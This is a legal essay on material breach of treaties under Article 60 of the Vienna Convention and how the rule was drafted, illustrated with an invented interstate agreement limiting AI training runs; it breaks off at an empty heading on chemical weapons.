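# Material breach in treaties: the importance of the provision, the harm caused, and commitments on AI

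## What a material breach is and what it permits

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. A material breach is a violation serious enough to let the other parties terminate the treaty or suspend it, which stops performance for a time. Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the general code on how states make, interpret and end treaties, sets out the rules. The Convention came into force in 1980 and has 119 parties by the United Nations' count. Much the same rules bind other states through custom, which is law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding. In the *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice relied on Article 60 even though the two states had made their treaty before either joined the Convention, holding that the article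 reflects custom in many respects.

Most violations are not material, and the treaty survives them. A state that receives a report a month late may complain and claim compensation, but it must still meet its own obligations. This rule, which can look unfair to anyone used to private contracts, exists because few courts have power over an unwilling state. Each government therefore judges at first for itself whether the other has broken the treaty, and a government that wants to leave has a strong motive to find that it has. If any violation were enough to end a treaty, such a government could easily find one in a long treaty with many reporting duties. The *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966), written by the International Law Commission (a United Nations body of lawyers) and later the basis for the Convention, notes that states denouncing a treaty had in many cases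 decided to do so "for quite other reasons" and brought up the violation as a pretext.

Under Article 42 of the Convention, a state can end, leave or suspend a treaty only as the treaty itself or the Convention allows. Even a grave breach does not end a treaty automatically. The injured side can seek to end or suspend the treaty, but it may prefer to keep it and press for performance.

### An invented agreement on AI

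Suppose that two states, A and B, sign an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). This example uses several technical terms. Developers train a modern AI model by running software over very large amounts of data to adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. One such process, from start to finish, is a training run. Compute is the chips and processing used to train or run AI systems. Engineers state the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in it. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it misleads its testers.

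A and B accept four duties, with figures as invented as the states:

1. Neither will carry out or allow a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP.
2. Each will declare every cluster of more than 10,000 advanced AI chips on its territory.
3. Each will run an agreed set of evaluations on its largest new models and report the results.
4. Each will admit the other's inspectors to declared clusters and, on request, to sites the other suspects.

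The agreement has no clause on breach or withdrawal, so the Convention's default rules apply. According to the preamble, A and B want to prevent either of them from building AI systems that people cannot control. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach the training threshold in about 116 days.

### The definition in paragraph 3

Paragraph 3 of Article 60 defines two kinds of material breach. The first is repudiation, in which a state declares or shows by its conduct that the treaty no longer binds it, without grounds under the Convention. If A announced that it would ignore the agreement, B would need no further argument to show a material breach. The second, which is much more open to dispute, occurs when a state violates a provision that is "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of the agreement. The object and purpose are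 what the parties wanted the treaty as a whole to achieve, as shown by its text, preamble and structure.

The training threshold is clearly an essential provision. The duties to declare clusters and admit inspectors are less obvious cases because they are ancillary and do not themselves restrain any AI system. But without them neither state could tell whether the other was staying under the threshold, and the International Law Commission chose its wording so that an ancillary provision could count as essential. Paragraph 3 does not mention the extent of the violation, the damage it caused or what the violator gained. Lawyers disagree about whether a trivial violation of an essential provision is a material breach.

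Paragraph 3(b) therefore sets a provision test, under which a breach is material because the provision violated is essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Under a harm test, a breach is material because of the loss or danger it causes the other parties, and under a gain test, because of the advantage the violator obtains or the burdens it avoids. Suppose A turns inspectors away from a building that later proves to be empty. A lawyer could well call that a material breach under the provision test, but would struggle to do so under the harm or gain test.

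### What the other parties may do

In a treaty between two states, the injured state may invoke a material breach as a ground for terminating the treaty or suspending it, in whole or in part. Under an AI treaty, for example, the injured state might stop reporting its evaluations but keep the rest of the agreement in force. Article 44 of the Vienna Convention gives states less choice on most other grounds, requiring them to act against the whole treaty unless the clauses in question can be separated from the rest.

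The phrase "invoke as a ground" also means that B cannot end the agreement simply by declaring it over. If A denies the breach, or admits it but denies that it was material, the two have a dispute, which the International Law Commission expected them to settle by peaceful means, like any other dispute.

Under Article 45, B can also lose the right to rely on the breach if it knows the facts and then agrees that the treaty continues, or behaves as though it does. This could matter for AI, where much of the evidence is secret. If B's intelligence service learned of an oversized training run and B carried on as normal for years to protect the source, A could argue that B had acquiesced.

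Now let three more states join. Paragraph 2 of Article 60 provides for three reactions, and they differ in who may act and against whom:

- All the other parties, if they are unanimous, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either between themselves and the violator or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. It may not terminate, because the remaining parties have an interest in the treaty as well.
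- Any party may suspend the treaty with respect to itself, towards everyone, if the treaty is of such a character that a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party" as to further performance.

The last of these, paragraph 2(c), matters most for AI. The International Law Commission had disarmament treaties in mind. If one party to such a treaty starts to arm, its neighbour cannot arm in reply without also breaking its promise to the parties that have complied, because a state cannot be armed against one country and disarmed towards the rest. Without 2(c), the neighbour would have to wait for unanimity while the threat grew. A limit on training runs raises the same problem, because a model that B trains in answer to A exists for everybody. But not every duty in a five-state AI agreement would necessarily meet the condition. A missed evaluation report hardly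 changes every party's position, though the text refers to the character of the treaty and the effect a material breach of it would have, so there is some room to argue about how closely one must examine the actual breach.

Under Article 60, then, the effects of a breach on the parties matter only in determining who may react once the breach is material. They are not part of the definition of a material breach.

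Two further paragraphs limit the right to terminate or suspend a treaty after a breach. Paragraph 4 preserves any provision in the treaty on what happens after a breach, so negotiators who dislike the default rules can write their own. Paragraph 5 exempts provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character, especially bans on reprisals against protected persons. For example, a state may not stop protecting prisoners of war because its enemy has mistreated some. This exemption covers none of the four duties in the invented agreement.

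### Notice, objection and delay

A state that wants to act on a material breach must follow the procedure in Articles 65 to 67 of the Vienna Convention. It notifies the other parties in writing of the measure it proposes and its reasons. It then waits at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If no party objects, it may go ahead by sending a formal instrument, normally signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister. It may revoke the notice at any time before the measure takes effect.

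If another party objects, the parties must seek a solution by the peaceful means in Article 33 of the United Nations Charter, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. After twelve months without a solution, any party to the dispute may ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation, which ends in a non-binding report. Under these articles, a party can take a dispute over material breach to the International Court of Justice only if the other party consents. In 1966 the International Law Commission had considered compulsory referral to the Court and judged it unrealistic. It concluded that in a deadlock each government would have to assess the situation and act as good faith requires.

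If A waits until the end of the three months to object, B must wait fifteen months in total before it can request conciliation. In that time, A's cluster could finish almost four more runs of threshold size, at 116 days each. The exception for special urgency shortens only the three-month period.

Hungary's attempt to end its 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia shows how a hasty termination can fail. The two countries had agreed to build a joint system of locks on the Danube, but Hungary suspended and then abandoned much of its share of the works. Czechoslovakia turned to a substitute scheme under its sole control, Variant C. On 19 May 1992, Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end on 25 May. In October, Variant C began diverting between 80 and 90 per cent of the river's water, which it returned to the main bed downstream.

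The International Court of Justice held that Hungary's notice in May had not ended the treaty. Czechoslovakia had built the works lawfully and broke the treaty only when it diverted the water in October, so Hungary had no breach to invoke in May. Hungary had also provoked the diversion by its own earlier violation, and the judges thought this would have damaged its right to terminate even if the breach had come first. Nor could Hungary rely on violations of other treaties or of general international law, because only a material breach of the treaty itself allows termination under this rule. The court also held that the treaty remained in force even though both sides had broken it.

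Applying the point about preparation to AI creates a problem. If A assembles and declares a cluster large enough for a forbidden run, it has not yet breached the treaty. On the Court's reasoning, B would have to wait for the run to pass 10²⁷ FLOP before invoking a breach of the threshold, and by then A may have most of what it wanted.

### Responses that need no material breach

B has other remedies, and most of them require only an ordinary breach. Article 1 of the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) makes a state responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, so a late declaration is enough. A must stop the violation, if it is continuing, and make reparation for the injury. B can claim this whether it keeps the agreement or ends it.

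If A refuses, B may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state takes to make the violator comply. The International Law Commission's commentary (2001) distinguishes them sharply from action under Article 60. Suspending a treaty under that article temporarily changes what the parties owe each other, whereas countermeasures leave the obligation in place and excuse the injured state from performing it only until the violator complies. That obligation need not come from the treaty that was violated. B could withhold its own evaluation reports until A resumed reporting, or withhold something it owes A under a trade agreement.

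B must meet strict conditions. It must first call on A to comply, then give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights before that. It may not use force or aim the measure at third states. The effects should be reversible as far as possible, which rules out many measures in AI. B can stop its reports and resume them at any time, but it cannot easily undo a large training run, because its engineers keep what they learned even if they delete the model. If B has misjudged the facts and A had broken no obligation, B has itself committed a violation.

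Above all, a countermeasure must be proportionate, or "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights at stake. Arbitrators do more than compare each side's losses. In the *Air Services* case of 1978, which the International Law Commission discusses at length, France had refused to let an American airline switch to an aircraft of a different size in London on flights from the west coast of the United States. The United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The French side lost rather more than the American side, but the tribunal did not find the response clearly disproportionate, because the principle at issue mattered to American aviation policy well beyond the one route. In a later case, Slovakia defended the diversion of the Danube by its predecessor, Czechoslovakia, as a countermeasure. The judges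 rejected that defence because taking control of a shared river deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

Harm is therefore an established measure of how strongly a state may respond to a breach. Article 60 contains no matching rule, though some lawyers read one into it. As the article is worded, B may end the whole invented agreement once a breach of it is material.

B may also respond in ways that break no promise, such as refusing to sell chips to A when it never promised to sell them. Lawyers call this retorsion, and B may do it even if A has breached no obligation.

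Many treaties let a party withdraw on notice, without showing that anyone has done wrong. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012) distinguishes this kind of exit from termination in response to a breach. Arms-control treaties commonly let a party withdraw when it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The jurist Schwelb, in a passage reproduced in *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, accepted that each party interprets such a clause for itself but held that it must decide in good faith. Withdrawal is often easier than termination for breach when a government suspects a violation but cannot prove it, or can prove it only by exposing its spies.

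A and B left out a withdrawal clause, so under Article 56 neither may withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice. It is doubtful that an AI agreement would meet either condition. Helfer recounts that Humphrey Waldock, who prepared drafts for the International Law Commission, wanted to list disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. His list divided the Commission, which compromised on the vaguer wording of Article 56. A state that leaves without a right to do so remains a party and may be in breach from the day it stops performing. Helfer points out in *Exiting Custom* that even a state that withdraws lawfully remains responsible for violations it committed before its withdrawal took effect.

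## How the Vienna Convention came to look at the provision

The International Law Commission developed the definition of a material breach between 1957 and 1966. In the spring of 1963 it had before it a draft that required the breach to be substantial and the provision to be one that the parties treated as a condition of joining the treaty. By mid-July the Commission had adopted a text that kept only the requirement about the provision. Its members still agreed that only a serious breach should count, but they never put that into the definition.

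### Hall's main object and the Tacna-Arica award

Waldock (1963), in *Second report on the law of treaties*, quotes at length the jurist W. E. Hall, who in the nineteenth century described two schools of thought and disagreed with both. One school held that the clauses of a treaty are inseparable, so that any violation releases the other party. Hall replied that this helps governments inclined to "play fast and loose with their serious engagements", because a slight infraction of a minor clause would release them from the whole treaty. The other school separated principal articles from secondary ones and held that only the violation of a principal article could end a treaty. Hall objected that any promise may have helped secure some other concession, and that one party cannot decide what is essential in the eyes of the other.

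Hall did not expect any rule to restrain a dishonest government, but he wanted a test by which "a candid mind" could judge a given case. He based it on the treaty's main object. If a state violates a clause that is material to the main object, or to one of several main objects, the other party is freed from the treaty. If the clause is unrelated to the main object, or has lost its importance over the years, the other party is seldom freed. This is close to the provision test that the Convention later adopted. In the passage that Waldock quotes, Hall does not consider how badly the state violated the clause.

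The Tacna-Arica arbitration of 1925 was decided on the harm caused by the alleged breach. The Treaty of Ancón between Chile and Peru had provided for a plebiscite in a disputed area. Peru argued that Chile had prevented the vote and had thereby released Peru from the plebiscite clause. The arbitrator, President Coolidge of the United States, held that abuses of administration could end such an agreement only if they created conditions serious enough to "operate to frustrate the purpose of the agreement". The plebiscite clause was clearly important, but he rejected Peru's argument because the evidence did not show a situation of such gravity.

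The Commission found little further guidance in court decisions. National courts had often said that a violation may entitle the innocent party to denounce a treaty, but nearly always in cases where their own government had chosen not to do so, so they did not need to work out the conditions. In the *Diversion of Water from the Meuse* case of 1937, Belgium claimed that it could suspend one provision of a treaty because the Netherlands had broken the same provision. The Permanent Court of International Justice found that the Netherlands had not broken the treaty, so it did not rule on the claim. Judge Anzilotti, dissenting, called the principle behind the claim "so just, so equitable, so universally recognized" that it must apply between states. His opinion supports a right to respond in kind, but it does not settle how serious a breach must be before the other party may end the whole treaty.

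### Fitzmaurice's fundamental breach

A much stricter proposal came from Fitzmaurice (1957), in *Report on the Law of Treaties*. Gerald Fitzmaurice was then the Commission's special rapporteur on treaties, the member who prepares drafts for the others to discuss. By Waldock's account, he worried more that states would abuse the right to terminate than that they would lack a sanction. He therefore allowed termination only for a "fundamental breach", one "going to the root or foundation of the treaty relationship between the parties". The breach had to be tantamount to denying the obligation altogether. It also had to have at least one of three effects:

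- It destroyed the value of the treaty for the other party.
- It justified the conclusion that nobody could have further confidence in the violator's performance.
- It defeated the purposes of the treaty.

Destroyed value is a version of the harm test, since it depends on what the injured party has lost. Coolidge had looked for defeated purposes in the Tacna-Arica case. Lost confidence is different, because a violation that does no measurable damage can still show the other side that it cannot rely on the violator. Suppose that A, in the invented AI agreement, hides a cluster of chips and has not yet used it. B has lost nothing so far, but it has good reason to doubt everything else A has declared. None of Fitzmaurice's effects concerns what the violator gained.

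He also let the injured state respond to smaller violations. It could answer with an exactly corresponding non-observance, or retaliate by not performing some other provision, but these were "particular breaches and counter-breaches" and the treaty itself continued. Even for a fundamental breach, he limited the right to terminate. A state could not terminate if the treaty was due to expire within a reasonable time, if the state had waited too long or condoned the breach, or if it had helped to cause it. It also had to offer to send a contested case to an independent tribunal.

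With one exception, Fitzmaurice limited termination for breach to treaties between two states. A treaty among several states could also be terminated for breach, but only if its obligations were reciprocal or depended on each other and one party had in effect repudiated the whole treaty. He thought no breach could justify terminating or withdrawing from a law-making treaty, or any other treaty whose obligations do not depend on what the other parties do.

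The Commission was too busy with other work to examine the report, and it passed to his successor, Humphrey Waldock.

### Waldock's two requirements

Waldock had the same general approach but thought that Fitzmaurice had put the concept "rather high". He preferred "material" to "fundamental", which might suggest that only a violation of a provision touching the treaty's central purposes could ever justify termination. Other provisions can matter just as much to a government deciding whether to sign. His example was a clause that sends disputes to compulsory arbitration. Such a clause is ancillary, since no state makes a treaty in order to arbitrate about it, but a government might have refused to join without it. A refusal to arbitrate would then go to the root of that government's consent. Waldock thus looked for the root in the moment when the parties agreed, whereas Fitzmaurice had looked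 for it in their relationship after the breach.

His draft article listed three forms of material breach. Two were repudiation and refusal to accept a compulsory arbitration or court clause, or the resulting award or judgment. The third and main form was "a breach so substantial as to be tantamount to setting aside" certain provisions. The commentary explains that this form contained "two restrictive elements": the breach had to amount to setting the provision aside, and the provision had to be one that the parties apparently regarded as a necessary condition of entering into the treaty.

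Suppose A declares a new cluster one week late. B may well have signed only because of the duty to declare, so the provision is important enough to qualify. But A has not set the duty aside, so under Waldock's draft its lateness would not be a material breach. If A stopped declaring clusters altogether, the breach would meet both conditions.

Waldock used the rules on reservations to find out which provisions the parties had regarded as necessary conditions. A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of certain provisions for itself. If the parties have forbidden reservations to a clause, they have shown that they would not accept a partner who refused it. Waldock conceded that reservations and breach are separate questions, but he saw enough connection between them to make the definition more objective, since a lawyer could consult the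 clause on reservations instead of guessing at motives.

Many treaties, however, do not mention reservations. For these, the Commission's draft rules allowed a reservation only if it was compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and Waldock borrowed this standard for breach. His draft covered any provision if failing to perform it would be incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The phrase "object and purpose", on which the modern definition rests, therefore began in his draft as a fallback for treaties that did not mention reservations.

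### The debate of 4 June 1963

Briggs, the American member, made the most damaging criticism. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 692nd meeting* (1963), he could accept repudiation and the refusal to arbitrate as examples of a material breach, but he objected to the words about the treaty's object and purpose. "Almost any breach would be covered by that provision", he said, and the whole criterion would then seem to fail. He doubted that the article had any basis in state practice or tribunal decisions. He wanted to let an injured state suspend a treaty while a court decided the matter. If governments would not accept that, he preferred to state only that a breach does not by itself end a treaty.

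Others objected to the link with reservations. Tsuruoka of Japan wanted the cross-reference deleted, saying that provisions that admit no reservations and material provisions overlap to some extent but are distinct ideas. Lachs of Poland would have kept it only for clauses to which the treaty expressly forbids reservations, because parties who think a clause important say so. Rosenne of Israel pointed out that a treaty between two states cannot have reservations, so every provision in it would count as important to both sides and "any breach would be a material one". By that argument, A's late declaration would entitle B to end the AI agreement.

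According to the record, Briggs and Rosenne both argued as though the clause did not begin with the words "so substantial". Waldock's draft addressed both arguments by making a breach of any provision, however important, material only if it amounted to setting the provision aside. Neither they nor anyone else asked the Commission that afternoon to delete that requirement.

Some members doubted that a definition was possible. Verdross of Austria argued that no objective criterion could separate material breaches from the rest. He said it was virtually impossible to tell which articles of a treaty on consular relations were material, so the Commission should either remove the word "material" or allow only suspension. Yasseen of Iraq favoured the word but called the idea "entirely relative", because a rule may matter greatly to one party and much less to another. He added that at the start of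 the twentieth century only a few writers had seen any need to distinguish a material breach from an insignificant one.

Castrén of Finland, who had tabled a shorter text of his own, came closest to a harm test. He said that a single provision might be of the utmost importance and that its breach might cause "very serious prejudice" to the other parties, who should then be able to denounce the treaty. He treated the importance of the provision and the damage from the breach as if they went together. They often do, but the late declaration shows that one can be present without the other.

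Tunkin, the Soviet member, thought Waldock had chosen his examples somewhat arbitrarily. He preferred a general formula, which he thought might be less precise but would be a better guide. The Commission eventually adopted something similar.

### How "substantial" disappeared

The Commission dropped the word between this debate and the close of its session on 12 July. The text that the International Law Commission (1963) then adopted defined a material breach as an unfounded repudiation, or the violation of a provision essential to "the effective execution of any of the objects or purposes of the treaty". The Commission had also removed the link with reservations and the separate entry for refusing arbitration, which the new formula could cover. Hall had spoken only of main objects, but under this text a provision qualified if it was essential to any of the treaty's objects.

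The wording about purpose had also changed subtly. Under Waldock's draft, the test was whether a failure to perform was compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The test in the adopted text is whether the provision is essential to that object and purpose, which a lawyer can decide without knowing anything about the violation.

The Commission's report on the session does not explain why "substantial" was omitted. The debate suggests that it may have been lost by accident. The word was in the opening line of the clause that contained the unpopular link with reservations, and members replaced that whole clause with a general formula. Or they may have thought that violating an essential provision was serious by nature, so that "substantial" would have added nothing. The commentary fits the second explanation a little better. It records that the Commission "was agreed" that the right to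 terminate or suspend must be limited to breaches "of a serious character", and then presents the definition as though it met that requirement. Both explanations are inferences, and the evidence for either is thin.

Several members of the Commission feared that states would invent breaches, and they accepted the article only on condition that another article contained proper procedural safeguards. Some of them wanted every such dispute to go to the International Court of Justice. A court with compulsory jurisdiction could have refused to end a treaty over a trivial breach, however material breach was defined. The Commission did not provide for one, so governments had to apply a looser definition largely by themselves.

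### Canada and treaties of restraint

Governments then commented, almost all of them on a different part of the article. Waldock (1966) collects their replies in *Fifth Report on the Law of Treaties*. Sweden endorsed the limit to material breaches and found the definition acceptable. Two governments, Australia and Portugal, addressed the gravity of the breach, but neither proposed changing the definition. Australia feared that the power to terminate a treaty among several states might be out of proportion to the breach, and Portugal wanted to allow termination only when the violation was "of a certain character".

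Most comments concerned who may respond when a treaty has more than two parties. Under the 1963 text, any other party could suspend the treaty between itself and the violator, but only the other parties together could terminate it or suspend it for everyone. Canada pointed out that suspending a treaty only towards the violator doesn't work when the parties have promised to refrain from something, because no state can resume a forbidden activity towards the violator alone. Canada therefore asked that each party be allowed to suspend such a treaty towards all the others without first getting their agreement.

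Waldock thought this too broad. He replied that states often ban an activity because it is contrary to the general interests of the international community, and that one violation does not usually make the ban less desirable among the other parties. He accepted the argument only for special types of treaty, such as disarmament treaties, where a breach by one party tends to undermine the whole regime.

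Canada's proposal would cover a limit on AI training simply because the limit is a promise to refrain. On Waldock's view, the parties would also have to show that one oversized training run undermines the arrangement for everyone. They could make a strong case if they accepted the limit because they feared falling behind one another. If they accepted it because they thought such runs endanger the whole world no matter who carries them out, Waldock's reply is stronger, since a second oversized run would only add to the danger.

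His own proposal went through three versions. As with the definition of a material breach, each redraft moved the condition further from what the violator had done. In his 1963 draft, a party could withdraw from the whole treaty if the *breach* was of a kind that would frustrate the treaty's object and purpose among the other parties too. The 1966 version applied if the *provision* was of such a character that one party's violating it would have this effect. The Commission's final text, now paragraph 2(c), applies if the *treaty* is of such a character that a material breach would radically change every party's position. The Commission also removed the right to withdraw and left only suspension.

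The rules on who may respond to a breach did take account of its effect on individual parties. The Netherlands and the United States objected that the 1963 text would let a state that had suffered no harm use a breach as a pretext. They wanted to limit the individual right of suspension to parties whose rights or obligations had been adversely affected by the breach. Waldock proposed replacing "rights or obligations" with "interests", because every party has some interest in seeing a treaty observed and the law should not discourage solidarity with the injured state. The Commission ultimately gave the right to a party "specially affected" by the breach.

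### The commentary of 1966 and the conference

In its final draft, the International Law Commission tidied the definition slightly, giving paragraph 3(b) its present wording. The commentary repeated most of what the Commission had written in 1963, but it now described members as "unanimous", rather than "agreed", that only a serious breach would be enough.

The few lines between that statement and the definition explain why the Commission chose "material" over "fundamental". The explanation is Waldock's and concerns only which provisions count. A party may have joined the treaty because of an ancillary duty, so violating such a duty must be able to qualify. This is a good reason for including more provisions, but it has no bearing on how serious the violation of any one of them must be. The Commission kept the wide choice of provisions in Waldock's draft but dropped his demanding standard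 for the breach, which had kept small violations out.

If the duty to declare clusters is essential to the AI agreement's purpose, A's one-week delay in declaring falls within the wording of the definition, but it is hard to believe that the members who unanimously required a serious breach meant to include it. B's lawyers would rely on the text and A's on the commentary.

Governments could have resolved this at the Vienna conference of 1968 and 1969, which adopted the Convention. The conference documents published by the United Nations (1971) list amendments to the article on breach from the United Kingdom and Switzerland at the final stage, and a text that the drafting committee revised after the conference had taken its decisions. The conference added the exception for humanitarian treaties, which the Commission's draft had lacked, but it changed the definition only in the part on repudiation,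 where "the present articles" became "the present Convention".

The same delegates took more care over a different kind of violation. The Commission had proposed that a state could escape a treaty if its representative had broken the state's own law on making treaties, provided that the violation was "manifest". Peru and the Ukrainian Soviet Socialist Republic moved to add that the violation must also be "of fundamental importance", and according to the United Nations, their amendment passed in committee by 45 votes to 15, with 30 abstentions. The drafting committee then applied those words to the law that the representative had broken, rather than to the violation. The resulting rule, now Article 46, applies only if the violation was "manifest and concerned a rule of its internal law of fundamental importance". A state relying on it must therefore show that the violation was obvious, though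 not necessarily grave, and that the rule was fundamentally important. Waldock's draft of 1963 would likewise have required a state relying on a breach to show something about both the breach and the provision broken.

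## Does any violation of an essential provision suffice?

To apply paragraph 3(b), a lawyer has to identify the treaty's purpose, decide whether the provision at issue is essential to it, and show that the other state violated that provision. None of these steps requires assessing how serious the violation was, and the main dispute about the definition is whether the lawyer must assess this anyway. The three steps are also less settled than they look, and a government can win or lose the whole argument on them alone.

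### Finding the object and purpose

Kritsiotis, in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*, counts seven uses of the phrase "object and purpose" in the Vienna Convention, which never defines it. The definition of material breach uses "object or purpose" instead. Taken literally, the "or" would cover more provisions, because a provision could qualify by serving only one of the two. Some French writers distinguish them, using "object" for the rights and duties a treaty creates and "purpose" for the result the parties hope to achieve. Kritsiotis thinks the odd wording is a historical anomaly or perhaps a drafting error, and much of the literature does not discuss it.

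The search for a treaty's object and purpose usually starts with its text, preamble and structure. In its 1951 advisory opinion on reservations to the Genocide Convention, the International Court of Justice also considered the Convention's origins and the aims of the General Assembly and the parties. It found that the Convention had a "purely humanitarian and civilizing purpose" in which the parties had no separate interests of their own. Few treaties have a purpose that is so easy to identify. The 1977 Danube treaty, for example, was meant to produce electricity, improve navigation and prevent floods, but it also obliged both states to protect water quality and nature.

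Judges can read the same treaty and disagree about its purpose. Kritsiotis collects the judges' opinions from *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), a case about Japan's research whaling. Judge Owada thought the whaling convention aimed at sustainable stocks and a viable whaling industry, and found no idea of a permanent ban in it. Judge Cançado Trindade warned against reducing its purpose to the protection or development of the industry. Judge ad hoc Charlesworth thought the overarching purpose was to create a system of international regulation. These differences would matter in a dispute over breach. If a state took a handful of whales without following the permit rules, it would have bypassed the system that Charlesworth regarded as the purpose. On Owada's view, a lawyer could more easily call the permit rules secondary, since taking a handful of whales threatens neither the stocks nor the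 industry.

The same difficulty arises in the invented AI agreement. If its purpose is to keep training runs under 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold is essential, and so are the declarations and inspections that reveal whether anyone has crossed it. The duty to run evaluations is then a useful extra. But the broader aim stated in the preamble is to keep either state from building AI systems that people cannot control. Given that aim, the evaluations may be as essential as the threshold, because a model trained below the threshold could still be dangerous. If B describes the purpose more broadly still, as trust between the two countries, almost any duty becomes essential, which was Briggs's complaint in 1963.

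A state that wants to end the treaty will therefore describe its purpose broadly, and the accused state will describe it narrowly. Courts have given little guidance on how broadly to describe it. Martti Koskenniemi, whom Kritsiotis quotes, observes that the International Court of Justice has never outlined how to apply the test or which criteria matter. Waldock called the principle "essentially subjective" when he discussed reservations in 1962, a year before he borrowed it for his definition of breach.

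### Deciding which provisions are essential

"Essential to the accomplishment" could mean that the parties cannot achieve the purpose at all without the provision, or only that the provision contributes a great deal to it. The International Law Commission clearly wanted some ancillary provisions to qualify, but the wording left even some delegates at Vienna in doubt. Jiménez de Aréchaga of Uruguay called the rule "unduly restrictive". He argued that a state that stopped applying an arbitration clause would commit a grave breach without violating anything essential to the treaty's object and purpose. Waldock had used the same kind of clause as his main example of an ancillary provision that should count.

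Jiménez de Aréchaga's reading fits the text better. A state may well sign because of an arbitration clause, but once the Commission tied the definition to the treaty's purpose, that inducement was no longer enough by itself to make the clause essential. It is easier to show that an inspection clause is essential. States can dam a river without going to arbitration, but a limit on hidden activity can hardly work without inspection.

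The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations (1963), which is separate from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is a harder case. Its preamble says that consular privileges exist so that consulates can work efficiently, not to benefit individuals. Yet Article 36 requires the authorities to tell an arrested foreigner that he may contact his consulate, and the International Court of Justice has held that this creates individual rights. A lawyer could argue that the duty to inform is essential to the treaty's purpose, because a consulate can't help a prisoner it doesn't know about. In the *Avena* case of 2004, the Court found that the United States had failed to inform 51 Mexican prisoners. Mexico wanted their convictions and sentences annulled, but did not try to end the treaty. The Court ordered the United States to review the convictions and sentences instead of annulling them.

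It is also unclear how much text makes up one provision. Suppose the duty to declare clusters in the AI agreement includes a 30-day deadline. If the deadline is part of the duty to declare, A violates an essential provision when it declares a week late. If the deadline is a separate provision, A has violated a provision that is probably not essential. By dividing the text finely enough, a lawyer can follow the literal wording of paragraph 3(b) and still avoid treating many trivial violations as material breaches. But this doesn't work for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because a single number has no minor part to separate from the rest.

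### Establishing the violation

An act that departs from the text isn't always a violation. Chatinakrob (2018) argues in *Material Breach and its Exception* that a material breach must also be a wrongful act under the law of state responsibility, so it must be attributable to the state, and the state must have no recognised excuse, such as force majeure. If an earthquake destroyed A's records and made a declaration impossible, A's failure to declare on time would not be a breach.

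The type of obligation matters too. Gomaa (1996), in *Suspension or Termination of Treaties on Grounds of Breach*, distinguishes obligations of result from obligations of conduct. A and B promised that neither would "carry out or allow" an oversized training run. If a company in A deceives the regulators and trains a model above the threshold, B will say that A promised a result and did not deliver it. A will answer that it promised to police its companies with reasonable care, and did so. The word "allow" helps A a little, because a government that tried to prevent a training run would not normally be said to have allowed it.

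Small violations can also add up. Twenty late declarations in two years could leave B unable to tell what A is building, even if B could tolerate each one. Similarly, when some parties agree to change a treaty among themselves, their changes to several provisions may together threaten its purpose although no single change does, a point Kritsiotis credits to Michael Bowman. Paragraph 3(b), however, refers to "the violation of a provision" in the singular and has no rule for adding violations together.

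### The dispute over minor violations

On the literal reading, any violation of an essential provision is a material breach. In their 2011 commentary on Article 60, Bruno Simma and Christian Tams remark that the test does not depend on "the intensity, or gravity, of the breach", although one might have expected it to. Kritsiotis quotes this with approval. Gomaa agrees and includes a heading on "termination or suspension for minor material breaches", which makes sense only if a breach can be both minor and material.

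Simma and Tams disagree with Gomaa about how the injured state may respond to a material breach. Simma and Tams treat proportionality as a general principle that also limits responses under Article 60. Gomaa holds that the response need not be proportionate beyond what the article's own mechanisms provide. If A's declaration is a week late and the deadline counts as essential, all three writers would call the breach material. B could then end the whole agreement on Gomaa's view, but Simma and Tams would require a response closer to the scale of the breach, perhaps a short suspension of B's own declarations.

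The opposing reading requires the violation itself to be serious. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987), a private but influential summary of the law, adopts this reading in comment b to section 335, under which only a "significant" violation of an essential provision is material. Frederic Kirgis defends the same requirement in *Some Lingering Questions about Article 60* (1989). More recently, Chatinakrob has written that the violation must be at least "substantial" and that a trivial one may not be enough. The sources in the footnote to that sentence give the claim only weak support. The footnote cites Waldock's 1963 report, whose draft contained the word "substantial" before the Commission dropped it, and the page on which Simma and Tams note that gravity is not the test. It also cites Federica Paddeu's 2018 book, although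 Chatinakrob has just reported her view that the definition does not explain the degree of the breach.

Both sides can find support in the rest of the Convention. Elsewhere, the drafters explicitly required a large effect. Under Article 62, for instance, a change of circumstances can end a treaty only if it would "radically" transform the obligations still to be performed. Paragraph 3(b) contains no such word, and the omission looks deliberate. Judge Oda gave a rationale for this reading in his dissent in the 1986 *Nicaragua* case. He accepted that a violation must reach a certain degree before it justifies termination, but he found "the touchstone of that degree" in the importance of the provision.

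The best reply comes from paragraph 2(c), which covers treaties under which a material breach by one party radically changes the position of all. If a trivial violation could be a material breach, it is hard to see how any treaty would fit that description. Kirgis's side can also invoke Article 32, which allows a lawyer to rely on drafting history when the ordinary meaning leads to a "manifestly absurd or unreasonable" result. The Commission's unanimous statement that only a serious breach should count would then carry real weight.

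### Chemical weapons

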